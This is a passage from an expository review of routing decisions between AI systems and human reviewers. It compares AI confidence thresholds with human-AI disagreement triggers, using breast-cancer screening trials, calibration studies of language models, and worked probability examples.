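Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of the confidence trigger for screening in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their AI gave each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. It cleared scans below a lower threshold, flagged scans above an upper one and left the rest to the radiologist. They called this "decision referral" and simulated it on past German scans.

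The researchers chose the thresholds using separate scans. A lower threshold of "97%" means that 97% of the cancers in those scans scored above it, and an upper threshold of "98%" means that 98% of the healthy scans scored below it. The table shows results from two screening sites whose scans the developers had not used in training.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared | Scans correctly cleared by the AI |
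|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI deciding every case | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Thresholds 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Thresholds 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Thresholds 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist overall, but with the middle pair of thresholds, the AI and radiologist together beat the radiologist alone on both measures. The combination worked because the AI was better on the scans where it was confident. Its AUROC for telling cancers from healthy scans was 0.982 on those scans, compared with 0.951 on all scans.

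The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not count any that the AI cleared and both human readers missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

PRAIM, described earlier, put the same approach into live use, but radiologists still read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, reading would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher (17.6% when radiologists read every scan), and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

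That calculation may understate the loss. Radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or about 1 in 7,700. Radiologists in the control group, who used ordinary software, found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or about 1 in 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists look less carefully, as they spent a median of only 16 seconds on each of these scans, but chance or differences between the patients could also explain the gap.

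### The Spanish trial and MASAI

A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 tested a screening strategy in which no human reads low-risk scans. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues studied 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes the trial as paired, meaning the researchers compared the two strategies on the same women.

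| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | | −63.6% |

Detection and recall both rose by about 15%, so roughly 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. Every seven extra recalls led to one extra cancer being found. The increases came from standard mammograms, while both rates stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays.

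This trial is the strongest evidence that an AI's confident negatives can replace human reading on a large scale. But leaving scans unread cannot itself find more cancers or recall more women, so both increases must have come from the scans that radiologists read with the AI's support. The trial therefore tested the sorting and the support together. A hospital that adopted only the sorting should expect less reading work but might not find the extra cancers.

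MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used a more cautious version. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading and counted interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Interval cancers are a particularly important check on a confidence trigger because they include cancers that the AI confidently missed. Since a radiologist read every scan, the result supports dropping the second reader for low-risk scans but provides less evidence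 about dropping both readers.

### Weighing two confidence scores

Confidence can also settle cases that both a person and an AI have judged. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on predictions of neuroscience results. Participants saw two versions of a study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The study used 503 judgments by 171 neuroscience experts on 100 such pairs, along with answers from three versions of the language model Llama 2.

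The experts rated their confidence on a slider. The models chose whichever version they found less surprising as text, and the difference in surprise served as their confidence. The method gives each judge a positive number for choosing the first version and a negative one for the second, with a size equal to the judge's confidence. It then adds the numbers:

Evidence = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> + *β*<sub>M</sub>*x*<sub>M</sub>

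Here *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>M</sub> are the human's and the machine's signed confidence. The weights *β* come from past cases and are larger for judges whose confidence better predicts the right answer. The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−evidence</sup>), turns the total evidence into a probability that the first version is real.

Suppose *β*<sub>0</sub> is zero, the human weight is 0.02 and the AI's preference for the second version contributes −0.9. A person who chooses the first version with a confidence of 80 adds 1.6, which brings the total to 0.7 and the probability to 67%, so the answer is the first version. If the person's confidence were only 30, the total would be −0.3 and the answer would be the second version, as the AI preferred.

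Adding a human made all seven possible teams of one or more models more accurate, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the experts on average. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for both experts and models, and the two groups found different questions hard. However, Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not the best at this task and questions on which people and models were close in accuracy. They warn that people would have little to add to a vastly superior AI. The method also needs a human answer to every question, so it doesn't save work.

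### Why confidence routing gained only 0.4 points

Confidence routing barely improved accuracy when Xu and colleagues tried it on a wider range of tasks. They used 1,586 questions on science, facts, long texts, reasoning and deception, with answers from more than 420 members of the public. On the 952 questions they kept for testing, the best routing rule was right on 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a net gain of four questions.

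Even perfect routing would have reached only 77.8%, because the people's majority answer could correct the AI on just 8.9% of questions. Xu and colleagues also blame the AI's confidence, which they found to be distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers. Their results for the questions on which the AI was least confident (usually the bottom tenth of each task) help to separate these two explanations:

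| Task | Least confident questions | AI right on all questions | AI right on least confident | People right on least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 87% | 30% | 45% |
| Understanding long texts | 16 | 81% | 63% | 38% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 62% | 26% | 28% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 68% | 33% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
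| Detecting deception | 17 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

On every task except deception, the AI was much less accurate when it was least confident, so its confidence helped identify errors. But people often did badly on the same questions: across all 122 questions, the AI was right on 38% and people on 35%. All four questions gained came from looking up facts and graduate-level science, the two tasks where people clearly beat the AI on this subset. Learned deferral could in principle have found such differences, but 12 or 20 questions per task would be far too few to train it.

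In detecting deception, the AUROC of the AI's confidence was about 0.50, so sending its least confident answers to a person would have been no better than sending random ones. Xu and colleagues still saw potential in this task because people and the AI noticed different things. In one set of conversations, people recognised attempts at manipulation while the AI recognised technical threats. A trigger based on the AI's confidence could not use this difference.

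Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only 5.4% of the time, so the study can't distinguish a tiny benefit from none. The participants were also not experts, and GPT-5-mini is a small model. Experts would probably have corrected more of the AI's errors, especially in science, and a stronger model would have made fewer errors.

### Stronger models and unfamiliar questions

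Larger models tend to report their confidence better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately impossible to answer without having been in a particular place. The larger model in each generation had the better Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best model score at 0.103, and the one human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing randomly among the four options and always claiming 25% confidence would score 0.188 on average.

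Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, had the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all of its confidence ratings were either around 25% or above 80%, so a hospital would have few useful thresholds to choose from. A new model therefore needs its own test, even if it comes from the same company as a well-calibrated one.

The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. Average stated confidence was about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89%.

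A model's confidence may match its accuracy on one task but not on the next. When Sánchez asked GPT-5.6 Sol harder questions about financial documents, its accuracy fell to 83% with only the relevant files available and 79% with many irrelevant ones added. Sánchez concludes that the models' confidence did not fully identify their wrong answers. Confidence thresholds used in medicine may also become less reliable when a hospital changes its scanners or patients, although those of Leibig and colleagues worked about as well at the two new sites as at the original six.

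A model's confidence can still help rank problems when the material is very unfamiliar. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved math problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each problem a probability of success, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, so a problem it settled had a higher score than one it didn't about 71% of the time. This is well above chance, even though the model had already left out the problems it considered least promising. But a threshold on these scores still couldn't remove most failures without also rejecting many successes.

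A model's search behavior can signal a likely error when its stated confidence does not. Sánchez limited how long the models could search the documents and made them answer when the limit ran out. With the irrelevant files added, GPT-5.6 Sol hit the limit on 25 of 123 attempts and was right on 44% of those, versus 88% of the rest. Sending those 25 answers to a person would have caught 14 of its 26 errors. The same rule would have meant reviewing more than half of Claude Fable 5's answers, and three of the other models never hit the limit. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, so a company would need to check such a rule on its own work before relying on it.

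## Disagreement and confidence compared as triggers

Confidence triggers tend to be used to save work by letting people skip cases, while disagreement triggers tend to be used to reduce errors by adding a second look at cases that somebody has already read. No published trial appears to have tested both on the same cases with the same review budget, so the comparison has to rest on calculations and on studies that cover parts of it.

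### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of disagreement and low AI confidence as triggers for review requires the same cases, the same reviewers with the same information, and the same total amount of human work. Suppose one hospital sends 180 of 1,000 scans to a reviewer because a radiologist and the AI disagree about them, and another sends 180 of 1,000 because the AI's confidence is low. The first hospital needs 1,180 human readings, because a radiologist has to read every scan before any disagreement can be found, while the second may need only 180.

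The amount of work also depends on how many people settle each case. De Vries and colleagues simulated a workflow in which the AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both clear a scan, and arbiters check the scans that only the AI flags. This workflow would save 31% of human readings if one arbiter settled each case, but only 19% if three did. Counting cases can also overstate the work. Reviewers in GEMINI spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the disputed scans, while an ordinary reading takes about 59 seconds on average.

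A comparison must also specify whose errors it counts. An AI's confidence score estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong. If the radiologist's answer is the one recorded, the score helps only to the extent that radiologists find the same cases hard. When the radiologist and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong.

### How a disagreement changes a confidence score

Let *s* be the AI's calibrated confidence in its answer to a yes/no question, and let *q* be the accuracy of a person whose errors are unrelated to the AI's. The two disagree if the AI is right and the person wrong, which has probability *s*(1 − *q*), or if the AI is wrong and the person right, which has probability (1 − *s*)*q*. After a disagreement, the chance that the AI is right is:

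*s*(1 − *q*) / [*s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*q*]

After an agreement, it is:

*sq* / [*sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

The table shows the results for a person who is 90% accurate.

| AI's confidence | How often they disagree | AI right after a disagreement | AI right after an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 14% | 93% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 97% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% | 99.4% |
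| 99% | 11% | 92% | 99.9% |

Disagreement from this person divides the odds that the AI is right by nine, and agreement multiplies them by nine. At 95% confidence the odds are 19 to 1, so a disagreement cuts them to about 2 to 1. Even then, the AI's answer is more likely to be right than the person's whenever the AI's confidence is higher than the person's accuracy on that kind of case. If a person is right half the time, the odds stay the same whether that person agrees or not.

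The formula fits the measured error rates quite well, even when it uses the AI's average accuracy instead of a confidence score for each case. For the French emergency X-rays, it predicts that the AI would be right in 44% of disagreements and 98.6% of agreements. The actual figures were 44% and 98.8%. For the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, it predicts 60% and 88%, and the measured figures were 62% and 85%.

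### Shared errors and poor calibration

Shared errors would produce a small gap like the one in the ten datasets. Suppose that the AI is 95% confident and the person is still 90% accurate overall, but gets only half of the cases right when the AI is wrong. The AI is then right in 75% of disagreements and 97.2% of agreements, compared with 68% and 99.4% if their errors were independent. Agreement and disagreement both become weaker evidence about whether the AI is right. The change matters more for the agreements, which nobody reviews, because their error rate rises from about 6 in 1,000 to 28 in 1,000.

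Difficulty has a similar effect. If people are right on only 70% of the cases where the AI is 60% confident, the AI would be right in 39% of disagreements, not 14%, and a hospital that automatically sided with the person would make far more mistakes than it expected.

Poor calibration can change whose answer the hospital should accept after a disagreement. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence but is right on only 80% of such cases. Using the reported figure in the formula gives the AI a 68% chance of being right after a disagreement, but the actual chance is 31%, so the hospital should accept the person's answer.

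*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) extends the idea to questions with several possible answers. Its method uses a confusion matrix, which records how often a person gives each answer for each correct answer, to allow for someone who often mistakes one category for another. In a test with noisy images and an older image-recognition network, adding a human answer increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the noisiest images from 6.5 to 8.0 percentage points. Recalibrating the combined probabilities reduced the gap to 3.4. A service that updates its AI's confidence after each human answer should therefore check the updated figures against known outcomes too.

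In screening, updating the AI's risk estimate with the human's decision requires separate human error rates for people with and without the disease. For example, a calibrated AI might put a woman's risk of cancer at 4%, and the radiologist might find 80% of cancers and raise false alarms for 5% of healthy women. Her risk then rises to 40% if the radiologist flags the scan and falls to 0.9% if the radiologist clears it.

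When a person disagrees with a confident AI answer, the answer should stand if the AI's record on similar patients, at that level of confidence, is better than the person's record on the same cases. The exception is when the person knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, such as a recent operation that explains the shadow on a scan, because neither record covers that situation.

### The same 1,000 cases under different rules

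To compare the two triggers, suppose that an AI judges 1,000 yes/no cases, with 98% confidence on 700 of them, 85% on 200 and 60% on 100. If these confidence levels are calibrated, it makes 84 errors. Suppose also that each person is 90% accurate and that all errors are independent.

A person who reads all 1,000 cases disagrees with the AI on 167 of them. Those disagreements contain 76 of the AI's 84 errors and 92 of the person's 100. The 167 cases where the AI is least confident contain 50 of the AI's errors and 17 of the person's. Reviewing disagreements therefore catches more of both the AI's and the person's errors for the same number of reviews, but the person must first read all 1,000 cases.

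The next table compares complete rules. In the last column, people also find the AI's uncertain cases harder. They are right on 94%, 84% and 74% of cases in the three groups, and their overall accuracy is still 90%.

| Rule | Human judgments | Errors if people do equally well on all cases | Errors if people find the same cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| One person decides every case | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
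| One person decides the 167 least confident cases | 167 | 51 | 71 |
| One person reads the 300 least confident cases, and a second settles disagreements | about 390 | 30 | 49 |
| One person reads every case, and a second settles disagreements | about 1,160 | 25 | 39 |

The fifth rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, makes the fewest errors, but the fourth achieves most of its advantage with a third of the work. Going from the third rule to the fourth takes about 225 more judgments and avoids about 21 errors, whereas going from the fourth to the fifth takes about 770 more judgments and avoids only five to ten errors.

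The fourth rule depends heavily on the AI's high confidence being justified. If the AI were right on only 94% of the 700 cases where it reports 98%, skipping those cases would raise the rule's errors from 30 to 58. The tree's errors would rise only from 25 to 30, because a person would still read those cases and dispute most of the AI's mistakes. Reading every case protects against a badly calibrated AI, which matters most when the AI is new or the patients have changed.

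### Comparisons with human answers

Researchers have simulated disagreement and confidence triggers on the same past mammograms. Sending human-AI disagreements to a further reader found more cancers, while letting the AI decide its most confident cases avoided more unnecessary recalls and saved much more reading. Both did better than ordinary double reading. But they used very different amounts of human work, so the simulations don't show which trigger would do better with the same amount of work.

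GEMINI comes close to a fair test of different agreement rules, because de Vries and colleagues specified 17 workflows in advance and applied them to the same women. When the AI replaced the second reader only for scans that it and the first reader both cleared, human reading fell by 37%, recalls fell by 12.2%, and the service still found every cancer that routine reading had found. When the AI also replaced the second reader for scans that both flagged for recall, using its strictest cut-off, reading fell by 44% but the service missed one cancer. A person read every scan first in all 17 workflows, so none tested a confidence trigger that clears scans without a human reading them.

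Xu and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of the two triggers when the same number of questions is reviewed. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in their low-confidence test group. In a random sample of 122 human-AI disagreements, the model would have been wrong on about 30 to 64, depending on how often it and the people gave the same wrong answer. Although confidence was a weak guide overall, selecting questions by low confidence caught more of the model's errors here because the people's majority answer was right only half the time and most disagreements came from human mistakes. Identifying each disagreement also required answers from at least three people.

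The worked example, where people were 90% accurate, gave the opposite result. It is probably the better guide for trained radiologists, but nobody has published the same calculation for them.

In exam grading, a confidence trigger would miss some disagreements. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) compared an AI's scores with official human scores for each part of a question. On one exam, the AI was closer to the official scores when it was more confident, differing by an average of 6% where it reported high confidence and 17% where it reported medium or low confidence. Across the assessments, 1,724 parts had high confidence and no request for human review, but the AI's scores on 87 of them (5%) still differed from the official scores by more than one point.

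A disagreement trigger with a one-point limit would have caught all 87, but examiners would first have had to grade all 1,724 parts. The study treats the official score as correct, so some of the 87 may be human grading mistakes that the AI's score exposed. A confidence trigger would have missed these mistakes too, because it would have accepted the AI's score without comparing it with an examiner's.

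### Indirect evidence from pairs of models

Disagreement between two AI models is much cheaper to study because there are no human readers to pay. These studies provide only indirect evidence about people, but they compare disagreement and confidence on the same questions.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) had a second model calculate how likely it would have been to produce the first model's answer, without writing an answer of its own. The second model can therefore assign a low probability to a mistake even when the first model was confident. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this signal separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's own uncertainty did for 12 of 15 pairs of models. When the researchers used it to decide which school maths problems to pass on, it did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

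Comparing a model with a near-copy of itself adds much less information. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small model with a compressed version that stores its numbers less precisely. Disagreement between them was about as informative as the original model's own uncertainty, which takes no extra computation to obtain. Adding the disagreement measures to the confidence scores raised the AUROC by only 0.009, to 0.691. Asking the original model again with the answer options in a different order raised it to 0.742. These results match the formula, because two versions of the same model share most of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

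People may be better than a second model at catching a model's errors, even when they are less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared how often groups of people and Google's Gemini would have corrected errors by Anthropic's Sonnet model. On seven of eight datasets, the people would have corrected more of the errors than Gemini would, although they were less accurate overall than either model. Studies of two models could therefore understate how much human disagreement adds to an AI's confidence as a signal of likely error, at least for tasks like these.

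Confident errors are the main reason to want a signal besides confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested AI systems that judge the quality of other systems' answers. On two of its tests, 21% and 12% of one judge's errors came with at least 90% confidence, so a trigger that sends only cases below 90% to a reviewer would have missed them. On a third test the share was 45%, but mistakes in the answer key explain much of that.

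The same study shows that choosing a confidence threshold takes data. A cautious method of setting the threshold sent a median of 32% of cases to a stronger judge with 96 labelled examples, and 13% with 384. Berger and colleagues point out that the hybrid confirmation tree needs no past data to get started, because it only checks whether two answers match.

### Predicting disagreement before anyone reads the case

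If software could predict which cases a person and an AI would disagree about, a service could escalate those cases without a first human reading. An AI's own confidence may not be enough to predict them. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) studied the moderation of online comments and found that a cheap model's confidence predicted disagreement among human raters no better than chance (AUROC 0.46). The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments, which divided the raters. Predictions were considerably better (0.75) when the study broke the question into smaller ones and measured how much the model's answers to them varied. The study covers only disagreement between people, and disagreement between people and an AI may follow a different pattern.

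*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to predict disagreement in medicine, using records from a chest X-ray aid already in service. The researchers added models that predicted whether the radiologist would disagree with the AI, how clinically important the finding was and how good the AI's prediction was. The software could then adjust how it presented each finding. Radiologists disagreed with the AI 6.5% of the time on average. The researchers estimated that the pipeline would reduce clinicians' burden by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements about urgent findings received a second reading.

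Sanchez and colleagues add that the balance depends on reducing false predictions of disagreement. This is hard when disagreements occur in only 6.5% of findings. A predictor that caught 80% of disagreements and wrongly flagged 10% of agreements would flag about 146 of every 1,000 findings, and 94 of those flags would be wrong. The 4.8% is also an estimate from past data, and it does not measure whether patients would have received better diagnoses.

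*Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) describes a related method that selects an expert instead of a case. It looks for the expert most likely to disagree with an AI trained on several experts' labels. The method calculates how the AI's prediction would shift if each expert's labels counted slightly more in training, then picks the expert whose labels would move it furthest toward the opposite prediction. It was tested on 98 cases in which six physicians had rated the quality of images of the cervix. Where the physicians were divided, the method found one who disagreed with the AI 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a simpler method that trained a separate model of each physician.

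Such an expert may raise an objection that nobody else would have thought of, but shouldn't have the deciding vote. If the expert contradicts the AI on 90% of the cases the AI gets wrong but also on 40% of those it gets right, an objection divides the odds that the AI is right by only 2.25. An AI with 95% confidence would still be right 89% of the time when the expert objects. The image quality ratings were also subjective, so the experiment could show whether the method found dissent but not whether the dissenters were right.

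### Why the size of the gap can mislead

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) compared a rule based on predicted human-AI disagreement with other ways of allocating the same amount of human effort. They used reviews of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scored all ten. A rule then selected a few aspects for which the human judgment would also be used, and a statistical model combined the scores to predict the average rating the reviewers gave the paper.

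The best simple rule ranks aspects by *β*² × *V*. *V* is the variation in human scores that the AI's scores cannot predict, and *β* measures how strongly that remaining variation relates to the paper's overall rating. An aspect is worth a reviewer's time only if both are reasonably large.

The average gap between human and AI scores doesn't measure how useful it would be to ask a reviewer. If an AI always scores clarity two points higher than reviewers do, the gap is large, but asking a reviewer is pointless because subtracting two gives the same answer. If the AI gives every paper 6 for originality while reviewers' scores are spread evenly from 4 to 8, the average gap is only 1.2 points, but the AI's score contains no information about which papers are original.

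When humans judged two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average prediction error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the best simple rule. Choosing two or three aspects at random gave an error 0.08 to 0.17 points higher than that rule, so predicted disagreement was hardly better than chance. These differences are substantial, given that human judgments on all ten aspects reduced the error for one AI model from about 0.70 to 0.48 points.

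The best rule chose the strength of the evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list of these three aspects did just as well. A service should therefore try a simple list of the questions on which its AI is least informative before building software to predict individual disagreements.

Tan and colleagues could not ask reviewers new questions, so they used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews of the same papers. They acknowledge that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. They also chose between aspects of a paper rather than between papers, and their target was the reviewers' average rating, which is not an independent test of quality. The study's warning about predictable gaps should still apply to scans. If a radiologist always recalls women whose scans the AI scores just below its cut-off,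 those disagreements are easy to predict, but a reviewer learns little from them about which women have cancer.

### Combining the two triggers

The fourth rule in the table of 1,000 cases uses the two triggers in sequence. One person reads the cases in which the AI's confidence is low, and a second person reads those in which the first person and the AI disagree. Because nobody reads the high-confidence cases, a service would also need the full human review of a random sample that Tan and colleagues recommend.

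A service that already has a person read every case can instead use the AI's confidence to rank the disagreements. The best order depends on whose answer stands if nobody reviews the case. If the person's answer stands, as in most hospitals, the reviewer should start with the disagreements in which the AI is most confident. A person who is 90% accurate is wrong in 68% of disagreements when the AI is 95% confident, but in only 14% when it is 60% confident.

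*Careful Judge* (2026) uses a score that could produce this ranking. The score is zero if the AI's answer matches a reference answer and equals the AI's confidence if it doesn't. In the paper, the reference is the correct answer, and the score is used to set the confidence level below which a case needs human review. If a radiologist's answer were the reference instead, the score would rank the most confident conflicts first. Live screening offers some support for this order. In the Hungarian programme, 10 of the 11 extra cancers were among the 457 scans that the AI rated most suspicious, out of 1,186 disputed scans.

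If the service is willing to let either the AI's or the person's answer stand, it should review the disagreements where the two answers are closest to equally likely to be correct. In the example with 1,000 cases, these are the 44 disagreements where the AI is 85% confident. The service could accept the AI's answer where the AI is 98% confident and the person's where the AI is 60% confident. Reviewing only the 44 disagreements would avoid 13 of the 19 errors that reviewing all 167 would avoid.

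The cost of an error can change the order again. The threshold rule described earlier weighs the cost of a review against the cost of an error, so each kind of decision has its own limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule for software that reads separate fields of a document, such as an amount or a date. Suppose a review costs £2 and leaves a 1% chance of error. A payment amount that would cost £1,000 if misread needs review unless it is at least 98.8% likely to be right. For a field where a mistake would cost £5, the limit is 59%.

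This rule can be applied to the updated probabilities. If the AI reads the payment amount with 95% confidence, its answer alone is not reliable enough. If a clerk who is 90% accurate separately reads the same amount, the probability that the AI is correct rises to 99.4% and no further review is needed. If the clerk reads a different amount, it falls to about 68% and the field goes to a reviewer. These figures assume only two possible answers. With many possible amounts, the AI and the clerk could disagree and both be wrong. For the £5 field, the service could accept the AI's answer even after a disagreement, because 68% is above the limit.

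The rule assumes that the service knows how accurate its reviewers are and what its errors cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that reviewers differ in skill, may make the same errors as the AI, can introduce new ones and may have a backlog. The price of a review is fairly easy to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates it by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly pay.

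The harm from a missed cancer or collapsed lung is much harder to quantify. A hospital could avoid quantifying it by sending every disagreement about a few dangerous findings to a reviewer, whatever the AI's confidence. Tan and colleagues recommend a similar exception for ethical problems in research papers. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews mentioned ethics, so their statistical rule never selected ethics for human judgment. Always asking a person about ethics added one human judgment per paper and worsened the predictions by at most 0.0071 points.
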